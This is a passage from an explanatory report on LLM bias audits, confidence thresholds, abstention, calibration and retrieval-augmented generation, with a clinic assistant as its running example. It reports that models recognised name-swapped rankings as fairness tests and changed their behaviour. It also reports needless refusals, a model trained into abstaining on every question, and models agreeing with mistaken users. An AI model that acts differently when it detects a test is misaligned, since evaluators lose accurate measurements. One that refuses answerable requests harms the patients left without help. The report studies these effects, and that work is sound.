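Newer models have since replaced those nine, and the 2026 results are mixed. *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness* (Tessler, Omar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 100 invented cases of dizziness, producing 2.04 million answers. The models referred homeless patients for mental health care 7.7 percentage points less often than patients with no stated background, and Black transgender women 12.2 points less often. The earlier study found bias in the opposite direction, so a developer cannot correct for bias with a fixed adjustment learned from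 another task.

Young and Matthews' pain audit, from November 2026, found much less bias. They tested 17 mostly small or mid-sized models in 24 configurations, varying the patient's race and sex, and none of the 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons across the whole study. On 50 cases written by clinicians, the largest difference in rated pain was 0.17 points out of 10. The opioid results were less precise, and for some models Young and Matthews could not rule out a gap of up to about 16 percentage points. The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity. For the same White male patients, the share of answers recommending the high opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93% depending on the model.

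These findings may differ because the tests used different patient details and questions. The large gaps mostly involve labels such as homelessness, and loosely defined decisions such as a mental health referral. Tessler and colleagues found that gaps shrank when a case contained clearer diagnostic information. The pain audit varied only race and sex, and gave the models a narrow question, but DeepSeek-V3.1's results for chest pain show that gaps can still appear under those conditions.

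A study of more capable models in hiring and lending found a similar null result. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The requests used 12 résumés, 12 credit files and 12 emergency cases, and only the names varied. The models scored applicants one at a time, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked applicants in groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction. In hiring, the models shortlisted 56% of applicants, and the gap between Black and White names was 0.2 percentage points, with a margin of error of less than half a point.

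A null result is worth little if the test could not have found a real difference, so Vohra and Ravikiran planted differences of known size in the triage rankings to see whether their method would recover them. It recovered 0.48 of a planted 0.50 but could not reliably detect planted differences of 0.10 or less, so the test could have missed real effects of that size.

Vohra and Ravikiran also found that when four applications differed only in the applicant's name, the models ranked them equally every time. When asked the purpose of such a request, the models usually identified it as a fairness test. The researchers got usable rankings only by hiding the comparison among applications of varying quality. A clinic's test messages should likewise look like ordinary messages from patients.

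### When a difference is justified

Some of these differences are medically justified. Age and sex affect the likelihood of a heart attack, and pregnancy changes which drugs are safe. A test that counted every difference as bias would penalise a model for using relevant facts.

The simplest answer is to leave out cases where the changed attribute matters, as Young and Matthews did when they excluded pregnancy and other sex-linked conditions from the triage audit. Another is to ask doctors about the altered cases too. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed the gender or tone of patients' descriptions and had three doctors judge each version, with no doctor seeing two versions of the same case. They kept only the cases in which the doctors' majority recommendation stayed the same. On these, the doctors' accuracy changed by 0.8 percentage points, while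 GPT-4o's fell by 3.6 and DeepSeek-R1-32B's by 14.2. These are older models, but the method works for any model. Its weakness is that doctors are biased too, and it will not detect biases that a model shares with them.

A simulation avoids this problem because the researcher decides what each fact predicts. In *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, Wu and Xiao (2026) asked four models which of two simulated patients should have priority. Some of the patients' details were linked to a hidden group, much as neighbourhood can be linked to race. Wu and Xiao switched those details to the other group's typical values and measured how much the models' choices changed. They compared this with the change in the choices of a simple statistical model that had learned from the same 80 examples.

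When the details predicted nothing about illness, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's choices still moved by 24 percentage points. When the details did predict illness, its choices moved by 21 points, close to the statistical model's 23. The evidence justified the second shift but none of the first, and a counterfactual test that reports only how much the answers changed cannot distinguish them.

### Why fairness measures conflict

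Comparing error rates raises another difficulty, because there is more than one reasonable way to do it. Suppose the clinic assistant flags messages about chest pain as urgent. It catches 90% of the patients who need urgent care and wrongly flags 10% of those who don't, whatever their age. Older patients need urgent care more often:

| | 100 older patients | 100 younger patients |
|---|---|---|
| Need urgent care | 50 | 10 |
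| Correctly flagged | 45 | 9 |
| Wrongly flagged | 5 | 9 |
| Share of flags that are right | 45 of 50 (90%) | 9 of 18 (50%) |

The error rates are equal, but a flag is much less reliable for a younger patient. The clinic could make the younger patients' flags 90% reliable by cutting their false alarms from nine to one. The error rates would then differ, because only 1.1% of the younger patients who don't need urgent care would get a false alarm, compared with 10% of the older ones.

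No amount of engineering removes this conflict while the model still makes mistakes. If *b* is the share of a group that needs urgent care, the share of flags that are right is:

0.9*b* ÷ (0.9*b* + 0.1(1 − *b*))

This changes whenever *b* does. As Young and Matthews note in the triage audit, Alexandra Chouldechova proved that such measures are incompatible when the groups' underlying rates differ, except in special cases such as perfect prediction, so a team has to choose between them. For emergencies, the clinic should probably put equal rates of missed cases first, because a missed heart attack can kill a patient, while a false alarm takes up some of a nurse's time.

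The choice of measure can also hide a problem. DeepSeek-V3.1's urgency ratings were about equally reliable for women and men, with hospital admission rates differing by at most 1.3 percentage points at each urgency level. A clinic that checked only these admission rates would have approved the model, even though it gave women the less urgent rating more than twice as often as men.

### Measuring bias in the clinic

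The clinic assistant's average error rate of 2% could conceal a large gap. Suppose the rate is 1.5% for nine-tenths of patients and 6.5% for the remaining tenth, who perhaps write in a second language. The average is still 2%:

(0.9 × 1.5%) + (0.1 × 6.5%) = 2%

Each day, the larger group's 9,000 messages produce 135 wrong drafts and the smaller group's 1,000 produce 65. The smaller group therefore sends a tenth of the messages but gets nearly a third of the wrong drafts. The clinic will find this disparity only if it measures the error rate separately for each group.

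Reading a few drafts at random would not be enough. A sample of 200 would contain about 20 from the smaller group, and about a quarter of the time none of those 20 would contain an error. A standard formula gives the number of drafts needed from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the gap, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no gap:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.015 × 0.985 + 0.065 × 0.935) ÷ (0.065 − 0.015)² ≈ 237

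The clinic needs about 240 drafts per group. A random sample would have to contain about 2,400 drafts to include 240 from the smaller group, though somewhat fewer might be enough because the clinic would know the larger group's error rate more precisely. If the clinic samples 240 from each group separately, it needs only 480. At three minutes a draft, checking them takes 24 hours instead of 120. The reviewers should not know which group a draft comes from, and the clinic must weight the results by group size if it also wants an overall error rate.

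Detecting a smaller gap requires a larger sample. If the rates were 1.75% and 4.25%, which also average 2%, the clinic would need about 730 drafts per group. Combinations such as older women who write in Hindi may be too rare to measure in live messages, so a counterfactual test with written cases is often the only practical check.

None of this works unless the clinic knows who belongs to which group. It can identify the language from the message, but ethnicity, income and gender identity are sensitive, and many countries restrict their collection and use. The clinic therefore needs a lawful basis for holding the data, which it should establish before launch. It can keep the data away from the assistant and give only the audit team access. Records stripped of identifying details may be enough for some tests, as they were for the triage audit, which added invented first names to them.

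### What mitigation has achieved

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to ignore irrelevant details. In Omar and colleagues' published study, prompting reduced bias in 67% of GPT-4o's cases, according to UCSF CODEX's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*. Bhansali, Westover and Goldenholz (2025), in *Is it possible to vaccinate AI against bias?*, tried a similar instruction on six leading models of the time. They wrote two versions of each of two epilepsy cases, one with a wealthy man and one with a poor woman. Without the instruction, the models were right in the diagnostic case 58% of the time for the man and 13% for the woman. The instruction narrowed this gap from 45 percentage points to 27, and the gap in the treatment case from 25 to 8.

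The averages hide opposite results. GPT-5.2's diagnostic gap disappeared, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's grew from 70 points to 100. Claude Opus 4.5 had no diagnostic gap to begin with, but only because it was wrong every time for both patients, so a team should always check accuracy alongside the gap. The experiment can't show which detail caused the bias, because it used only two cases and changed sex, origin and wealth together.

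The triage audit found the same unevenness. An instruction to be fair lowered Gemini-3-Flash's ratio of women to men given the less urgent rating from 1.34 to 1.10 without reducing the model's accuracy, but it raised GPT-4.1-Nano's share of changed answers from 9.9% to 38.1%. Removing name, age and gender cut Gemini-3-Flash's changed answers from 11.7% to 0.5%, but a clinic usually needs to know a patient's age.

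Another approach is to supply missing facts. Wong suggests stating the patient's location so that the model does not have to infer it from the language. When the prompt placed the patient in the United States, the emergency rate rose from 0% to 73.3% in Hindi and from 0% to 46.7% in Japanese. But the rate also rose to 96.7% in Chinese, compared with 40% in English, so the gap between the highest and lowest rates grew from 30 points to 57. Asking patients for more clinical detail may work better, since Tessler and colleagues saw gaps shrink in clearer cases. However, they did not test follow-up questions in a live product. Because the same fix can help one model and harm another, the clinic has to repeat its group comparisons whenever it changes the model or the instructions.

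## When a system should answer, ask or decline

If the clinic assistant's draft is too likely to be wrong, the assistant can ask the patient for a missing detail or abstain, which means declining to answer. The best choice among sending, asking and abstaining depends on how likely the draft is to be right and how much harm an error would do.

### The confidence threshold

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs *L* points and abstaining earns nothing. An answer with probability *p* of being right then earns, on average:

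*p* − *L*(1 − *p*)

This is more than zero only if:

*p* > *L* ÷ (1 + *L*)

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold. Answering is better than abstaining when the probability of being right is above it. If an error does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good, *L* is 9 and the threshold is 90%. If it does 99 times as much harm, the threshold is 99%. An ordinary accuracy test has no penalty for errors, so *L* and the threshold are both zero and guessing is always better than abstaining.

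*Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) suggests an *L* of 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis. A single number for all of medicine is probably too coarse, because the harm from an error also depends on what the answer recommends. A patient wrongly sent to the emergency room loses an evening, but one wrongly told to wait until Monday may die. An assistant that is 80% sure of its answer may therefore be right to send someone to hospital but wrong to tell them to wait.

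The formula also assumes that abstaining costs nothing. That is roughly true at eleven in the morning, when a nurse can answer within the hour, but not at two in the morning, or for someone who has no doctor. If abstaining costs *a* points, the assistant should answer when *p* − *L*(1 − *p*) is greater than −*a*, which gives:

*p* > (*L* − *a*) ÷ (1 + *L*)

With *L* at 9 and *a* at 2, the threshold falls from 90% to 70%. Sending a draft that is 80% likely to be right earns 0.8 − 1.8 = −1 on average. That is worse than abstaining during the day, which earns 0, but better than abstaining at night, which earns −2, so at night the patient is better off receiving the draft.

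The same arithmetic applies to a whole day at the clinic. Suppose the 1,000 drafts to which the assistant assigns the lowest confidence contain 150 of the day's 200 errors. The table gives the clinic's total score for three policies.

| Costs | Send all 10,000 | Withhold the 1,000 least certain | Withhold all |
|---|---|---|---|
| *L* = 9, *a* = 0 | 8,000 | 8,500 | 0 |
| *L* = 9, *a* = 2 | 8,000 | 6,500 | −20,000 |
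| *L* = 99, *a* = 0 | −10,000 | 4,000 | 0 |

Of the 1,000 doubtful drafts, 85% are right, so withholding them helps when the threshold is 90% and hurts when it is 70%. Refusing everything is by far the worst policy when patients have no other source of help, and a team that considers refusal safe is assuming, perhaps without noticing, that *a* is zero. But if *L* is 99, sending every draft is worse than sending none, even though 98% of them are right.

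### Telling the model what an error costs

The simplest way to apply a threshold is to put it in the prompt. Kalai and colleagues call a test an open rubric if its prompt states the scoring rule. They gave the 4,326 SimpleQA questions to four leading models of late 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They used penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 for a wrong answer, and the prompt expressed each penalty as an equivalent credit for abstaining. A penalty of 3, for example, became 75% credit, since under either rule a model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right.

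Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple safeguard in which the model answered each question twice and then judged whether its answers agreed. It gave the first answer if they did and abstained otherwise. (When errors carried no penalty, it chose the better of the two answers instead.) On the ordinary test, with no scoring rule in the prompt, this check reduced wrong answers but cut Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. Under the open rubric, the check raised every model's score at every penalty. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5's average score per question rose from 0.18 to 0.30.

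The models abstained more as the penalty grew, but not nearly enough. Without the check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so a program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have scored higher.

Other researchers found that models hardly respond to penalties. Mohamadi, Wang and Li gave 11 leading models questions in maths, medicine and science with penalties of up to 100. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of the questions wrong. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, got much the same result with ten models. The prompts may explain part of the difference. Kalai and colleagues told the models the probability below which to abstain, but in the other two experiments the models had to work it out from the penalty. Models may also be better at recognising that they don't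 know an obscure date than that their reasoning has gone wrong.

A model that abstains often may still be ignoring the threshold in its prompt. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models. At a stated threshold of 75%, adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but it fell by 0.8 percentage points because the models were responding to the wording rather than the threshold. The largest models may do better, but before a clinic relies on a threshold in the prompt, it should check that raising the threshold makes its assistant abstain more.

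A more dependable design keeps the threshold outside the model. The model drafts an answer, a separate step estimates the probability that the draft is right, and ordinary software compares that estimate with the threshold. Wang, Zhou and colleagues tried this with the models' own stated confidence on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. At penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini's average score, rescaled for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.54 to −0.09. All ten models improved, but none reached zero, the score for declining every question. The rule was correct, but the models' stated confidence was too high, so too many wrong answers passed the threshold.

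### Estimating confidence

A model's confidence estimates are calibrated if they match how often its answers are correct. For example, about 80% of the answers that a calibrated model gives with 80% confidence are correct.

Confidence estimates must be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, as well as being calibrated. If the clinic assistant attached a confidence of 98% to every draft, it would be perfectly calibrated, because 98% of its drafts are right, but nobody could use the figure to find the 200 wrong ones. Researchers usually measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect.

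The easiest estimate to obtain is the model's own stated confidence, but its reliability varies greatly between models. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol stated an average confidence of about 98% and was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the ordinary version of the same test and slightly overconfident when the relevant evidence was buried. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared 15 models on 200 questions and found that a more accurate model is not necessarily better calibrated. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that overconfidence grew as its test tasks got harder, which is a problem because a confidence threshold is supposed to catch the hard cases.

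Developers can train a model to state its confidence more accurately. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), such training cut the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy from 38 percentage points to 5, with accuracy almost unchanged. A deployer that can't retrain the model can recalibrate its stated confidence by testing it on questions with known answers and replacing, for example, a stated 98% with the observed accuracy of 82%. Recalibration corrects the figures, but it can't make the model better at ranking its right answers above its wrong ones. The test questions also have to resemble those the product will be used for. When Moon recalibrated small models on one set of trivia questions and tested them on another, with a confidence threshold of 75% for answering, the models did worse than if they had always abstained.

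Another source of evidence is the probability that the model assigns to each word. A run of low probabilities may mean that the model is guessing. Shapiro, Taneja and Goel (2026), in *HALT*, trained a small network to detect hallucinations from the 20 highest probabilities at each step of an answer. It reached an AUROC of 0.72 on a mixed collection of hallucinations, compared with 0.56 for a method that used only the answer's length. The method needs little compute because the model has to write only one answer. But a low probability may reflect a choice between two phrasings of the same fact, and a model can assign a high probability to a false statement.

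A product can also ask the model the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Simple comparison would count "500 mg" and "half a gram" as different answers, so a method called semantic entropy first groups the answers by meaning. If *pᵢ* is the share of answers in group *i*, the semantic entropy is:

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*

Ten answers with the same meaning give an entropy of 0, and an even split between two meanings gives 0.69. High entropy suggests that the model is guessing, while low entropy suggests a consistent answer, which may still be wrong.

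### Errors that the model repeats

Any method based on agreement between a model's answers will miss an error that the model makes every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took questions that four open models had got wrong and sampled 15 more answers to each. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between samples, but 0.36 to 0.54, about chance or worse, on errors that stayed the same in all the samples. The two-answer check in the open-rubric experiment has the same weakness.

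Bigger models may not solve this. In the model families that Tan and colleagues tested, larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many repeated errors, or slightly more. Those models are now old, but if newer ones follow the same pattern, a growing share of the remaining errors will be ones that checking for agreement can't detect.

Medical questions show how often a system can repeat the same wrong answer. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) tested a system built on a small open model by having it answer each question eight times. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, all eight answers agreed for 746 questions, and 100 of those unanimous answers (13.4%) were wrong. On a harder, expert-level set, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong. Current leading models would make fewer errors, but a clinic would still be unwise to treat agreement as proof that an answer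 is correct.

Wang, Wang and Yang challenged the unanimous answers by searching for evidence against each one and asking the model again. Across three sets of questions, the model changed 14.0% to 26.5% of its wrong answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of its right ones. A changed answer is therefore a useful warning of error, but the model kept at least 73% of its wrong answers.

Models seldom share their consistent errors, so a different model may be better at catching them. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. Adding signals from a second model improved detection of repeated errors for all four models tested. Two models that learned from the same mistaken web page could still give the same wrong answer, so agreement between models is weaker evidence than a document that settles the question.

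### Guarantees from past cases

Conformal prediction and related statistical methods can turn a confidence score into a guarantee about errors. The clinic would test different thresholds on past messages whose right answers it knows, and choose one with few enough errors that the true error rate is very probably below a target. The guarantee holds however poor the confidence score is, but with a poor score the system answers fewer questions.

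Such guarantees can be loose. With a target of at most 15% errors, Wang, Wang and Yang's system could answer 55% of the unanimous exam questions, and 9.0% of its answers were wrong. That guarantee would be useless to a clinic whose drafts are already 98% right. Tighter targets need more data. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, the clinic would need 299 past answers above the threshold with no errors, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%. For a rate below 0.1%, it would need about 3,000.

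The guarantee also assumes that future cases resemble past ones. A new drug, a flu season or an update to the model can break that assumption without any visible sign. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) found that accuracy could fall below the promised level when the calibration examples came from a different model. The guarantee can also fail when the question stays the same but the conversation around it changes. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026), a method that should have included the right answer among its candidates 90% of the time did so only 74% of the time when the model was shown others unanimously giving a wrong answer. A patient who writes that everyone in their support group doubles the dose might have a similar effect, though the experiment didn't test this.

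Most of these guarantees are averages over all cases, so one could hold for the clinic as a whole and fail for the tenth of patients who write in a second language. The clinic can calibrate each group separately if it has enough data. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) reports that thresholds that vary with the features of a case are more reliable for subgroups than a single threshold.

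### Coverage and training to abstain

A higher threshold usually reduces errors among the answers a system gives, but also the number of answers. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this trade-off with two measures. Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. The paper compares a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right with one that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first model hallucinates less, but the second might do just as well if it answered only the 5% of questions on which its confidence was highest. To find out which is better at abstaining, a tester has to compare them at the same coverage.

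Developers have tried to build caution into the model by giving points for "I don't know" during training and taking them away for errors. Mohamadi, Wang and Li trained a small model this way on hard maths problems. A penalty of 1 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 6.25% and left 87.6% of all responses correct, about one percentage point fewer than with no penalty. A penalty of 10 cut wrong answers to 2.75%, but the model abstained on 34% of the problems.

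This kind of training can go too far. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, trained two small models on medical exam questions, with 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.3 for "I don't know". One model reduced its wrong answers from 32.5% to 10.3%, but its correct answers also fell, from 67.5% to 48.0%. The other abstained on every question after training. It had been right only 47% of the time, and the threshold formula, with *L* at 1 and *a* at −0.3 (negative because abstaining earned points), gives a threshold of 65%. This suggests that unless the model could distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, it would score best by always abstaining. The test used only about 100 questions, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

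Trained caution is also hard to adjust and can be fragile. Moon trained one model to abstain according to a stated threshold. With the threshold at 75%, the model answered just 1% of questions, but adding the line "Keep your reply to a few words" raised that share to at least 93%. Many products include a similar instruction, so a clinic should test abstention with its complete prompt. Zhang and colleagues got better results by training models only for accuracy and using an external threshold to decide when to abstain. At equal coverage, this approach had an average risk 1.5 to 9.4 percentage points lower than three methods that train a model to abstain, and the threshold could be changed without retraining. These experiments used small open models and short factual questions, but they support the same design as the penalty experiments do.

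Simple instructions can also cause needless refusals. In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), researchers told GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to abstain when evidence was missing, and the models declined 10% of the questions they could have answered. The test was small and the models are old, but at that rate the clinic assistant would needlessly turn away about 1,000 patients a day. The assistant can often avoid this by declining only part of a question. If a patient asks what a drug does and whether to double the dose, it can explain the drug and leave the dose to a nurse.

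### Asking instead of guessing

Sometimes the assistant is unsure only because the patient has left something out. Suppose a patient asks at night whether ibuprofen is safe with "my heart tablets", which another hospital prescribed and the clinic's record doesn't list. The assistant's best answer is 80% likely to be right, and the name of the tablets would raise that to 97%. With *L* at 9 and *a* at 2, answering at once earns −1 on average and abstaining earns −2. If the patient replies to a question, the answer earns 0.97 − 0.27 = 0.70. If 30% of patients never reply and so get no answer, asking earns:

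(0.7 × 0.70) + (0.3 × −2) = −0.11

Asking is the best choice here, and remains so as long as more than about 37% of patients reply. However, this calculation does not include the delay that each question causes. If a possible reply would point to an emergency, the message should include the urgent advice along with the question.

A question helps only when the patient can supply the missing information. If the assistant doesn't know whether two drugs interact, asking the patient won't help. The product therefore needs to separate uncertainty about the patient's situation from uncertainty about medicine, which a single confidence score can't do. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) studied AI agents that ask for clarification and found that their stated confidence was consistently higher than their success rate. The confidence scores were still useful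 for ranking cases, so a clinic could use them to decide which messages most need a question, but it would have to recalibrate them before comparing them with a threshold.

Models may ask for clarification too rarely for the same reason they guess too often. Kalai and colleagues note that right-or-wrong tests give no credit for asking.

### Telling users about uncertainty

A system can also answer and say that it is unsure, but whether this protects users depends on how they respond to the warning. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine expressed doubt in the first person, as in the paper's title, people agreed with it less often and gave more accurate answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but..." had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.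 The first-person wording reduced people's reliance on wrong answers but did not eliminate it.

The rest of the answer also affects how much people trust it. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) found that people overestimated models' accuracy when they read the models' ordinary explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident but did not make the answers more accurate. People judged accuracy better when the explanations were reworded to match the model's own confidence. The clinic assistant should therefore keep a doubtful answer short, because a page of detail may cancel out the warning at the top.

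Showing a percentage is risky unless the clinic has checked it. A patient who sees "98% confident" expects 2 wrong answers in 100, but if the assistant were as overconfident as GPT-5.6 Sol was, there would be 18. A fixed disclaimer such as "AI can make mistakes" appears on right and wrong answers alike, so it can't help anyone tell them apart. At best, it makes people a little more wary of every answer.

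Some people ignore warnings, and Kalai and colleagues suggest that withholding a low-confidence answer may be better for them. If the assistant does send a doubtful answer, it should specify what is uncertain and tell the patient what to do about it. "I can't see which heart tablets you take, so don't take ibuprofen until a pharmacist has checked" is more useful than a percentage, because the patient can act on it without making a medical judgement.

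### Who should set the cost of an error

The formulas need values for *L* and *a*, and the organisation that sets them usually does not bear the harm. Suppose each right draft the clinic sends saves it $5 of a nurse's time, while each wrong one saves nothing and costs it $20 on average in complaints and extra appointments. For the clinic, *L* is then 4 and the threshold is 80%. A patient who could lose a kidney might set *L* at 99, which raises the threshold to 99%. The clinic would profit on average from sending drafts that are between 80% and 99% likely to be right, but the patient would want it to withhold them.

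The clinic may also have reason to make the system too cautious. If a wrong answer might bring a lawsuit and a refusal has no consequences for the clinic, its safest choice is to have the system refuse anything difficult. Patients then go without answers, which does the most harm to those who can't afford to see a doctor.

Letting each patient choose the threshold would not solve this, though developers are working on models that allow it. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, proposes training a single model to adjust its caution to a level set by the user. Patients often know *a* better than anyone, since they know whether they can reach a doctor tonight, but they can rarely judge *L*, which requires knowing what could go wrong.

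Clinicians and patient representatives should set *L* together for each type of advice, such as opening hours, medicines and new symptoms. They should do so before anyone calculates how many nurse hours each threshold would save, and the clinic should publish the values. The developer's default shouldn't determine *L*, since the developer also gains when its product answers more messages.

Setting *a* is harder because it differs between patients. The formula gives a lower threshold for people with no other source of care, but then the poorest patients get the least reliable answers. The clinic can avoid much of this problem by reducing *a*. If a nurse takes the messages that the assistant declines at night, abstaining does less harm to every patient, and the clinic can keep the threshold close to 90% for all of them.

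## Checking answers against sources

A confidence threshold determines which of the clinic assistant's drafts go out, but it doesn't make them more accurate. To improve accuracy, the assistant can look up relevant documents before it answers, and the clinic can compare each draft with those documents before a patient sees it. Much of the evidence on how well these methods work comes from legal research, where an answer is of little use without its sources.

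### How retrieval-augmented generation works

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system finds relevant documents first and the model answers from them. Suppose a patient asks whether ibuprofen is safe with ramipril, a blood pressure drug. Before launch, the developer had divided the clinic's guidance into short passages and indexed them. When the message arrives, a search program looks for passages that share its words or have a similar meaning. To compare meanings, the program converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and finds the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. The product adds the best few passages to the prompt and tells the model to answer from them, and the model writes a draft that cites them.

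Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested commercial RAG products for lawyers in *Hallucination-Free?* and found that each step can fail. The search may return the wrong document. When asked to define the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated legal term. The clinic's search could similarly return guidance on ibuprofen gel when the patient takes tablets.

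A model given the wrong documents should flag the problem, but many models use the closest match instead. Demir (2026) tested this in *Commit or Abstain?* with passages from US court opinions that each cite an earlier case. The models had to pick the description of the earlier case's ruling from a list that included "none of these". In 1,670 of the 5,314 items, Demir had replaced the right description with a similar one from another case, so "none of these" was the correct answer. Six general language models picked a wrong description in 38% to 86% of those items.

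The search may also find a document that is on the right subject but out of date. Lexis+ AI presented the rule from a California case, *Arturo D.*, as good law, and cited the later case that had overturned it. An outdated passage can match a question as closely as a current one, so similarity alone won't reveal the problem. The clinic has to date its guidance and remove old versions from the index.

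A model may misread a document even when it has the right one. One court opinion described an announcement by the company behind the online game Second Life that it would recognise players' intellectual property. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, a Thomson Reuters product, attributed the recognition to the court. A model could make the same mistake with a medical leaflet that quotes a common myth to correct it.

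Finally, the model may add a claim that no document supports. The Westlaw product described a nonexistent paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules. In the clinic, the guidance might be to avoid ibuprofen with ramipril, and the draft might add that a single dose is harmless.

### Citations that exist and citations that support

RAG makes it easier to cite real sources, because the product can link to the documents it retrieved, but those documents may not support the answer. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, and it linked to a real case that another judge had decided. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, which was true of this one only in the narrow sense that the case existed.

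Unsupported citations are common. By October 2026, according to Demir, a public tracker listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, and in 933 of them someone had cited a real authority for a proposition it did not support. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that the source must also support the claim for the relevant jurisdiction, date and court. Similarly, a medical passage on safe painkillers for adults may support a draft word for word and still be wrong for a patient who is pregnant or has kidney disease.

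*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) distinguishes five kinds of citation error. Looking up the reference reveals a nonexistent case or a mismatched case name, but someone has to open the case to find a wrong page number, an altered quotation or a misstatement of its contents.

A missing citation can also be a sign of error. Magesh and colleagues saw the Westlaw product repeat propositions from overruled cases without citing the cases. They suspect it wrote each statement first, then looked for citations and left out any case marked as bad law. If so, leaving out those cases removed the evidence a lawyer needed to spot the error. When the clinic assistant finds no valid source for a sentence, it should delete the sentence or flag it.

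### How often commercial legal tools hallucinated

Legal publishers promoted RAG as a cure for hallucination, and a Thomson Reuters executive said it reduced the problem "to nearly zero". Magesh and colleagues tested such claims with 202 questions. They preregistered the study, publicly recording the questions before collecting any answers, so they could not choose the ones that the products got wrong.

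| Type of question | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General legal research | 80 | A question from a bar exam |
| Specific to a place or time | 70 | Whether employers in one group of states must accommodate a disability that makes commuting hard |
| Factual recall | 30 | Who wrote a particular opinion |
| False premise | 22 | A request for a case showing that a pedestrian can steal sunlight from solar panels |

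An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. It was incomplete if the product declined to answer or gave correct facts without citing a source, and accurate if it was correct and properly supported. The researchers graded the answers by hand. Another grader, who had not seen the original grades, graded 48 of the answers and matched the original grade on 85.4% of them.

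Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and 18% incompletely, and hallucinated on 17%. For Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, the figures were 42%, 25% and 33%. Thomson Reuters's other product, Ask Practical Law AI, hallucinated about as often as Lexis+ AI, but only about 19% of its answers were accurate, because 62% were incomplete. GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the questions, according to *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025).

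The comparison with GPT-4 favours RAG but doesn't isolate its effect. GPT-4 had no search tool and was instructed not to hedge unless necessary, which may have encouraged guessing. The legal products differed from GPT-4 in other ways that their makers did not disclose. The percentages also don't show how often a lawyer would encounter a hallucination in everyday use, because the researchers deliberately chose challenging questions.

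The products showed which documents they had retrieved, so the researchers could often infer what had gone wrong. For each product, the table gives the share of hallucinated answers that each cause contributed to. Some answers had several causes.

| Cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source did not apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
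| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreeing with a mistaken user | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Better search would probably have helped Lexis+ AI most. Westlaw's product more often found useful documents but drew the wrong conclusion from them. Its answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words to Lexis+ AI's 219, which left more chances for error.

### The dispute over the study

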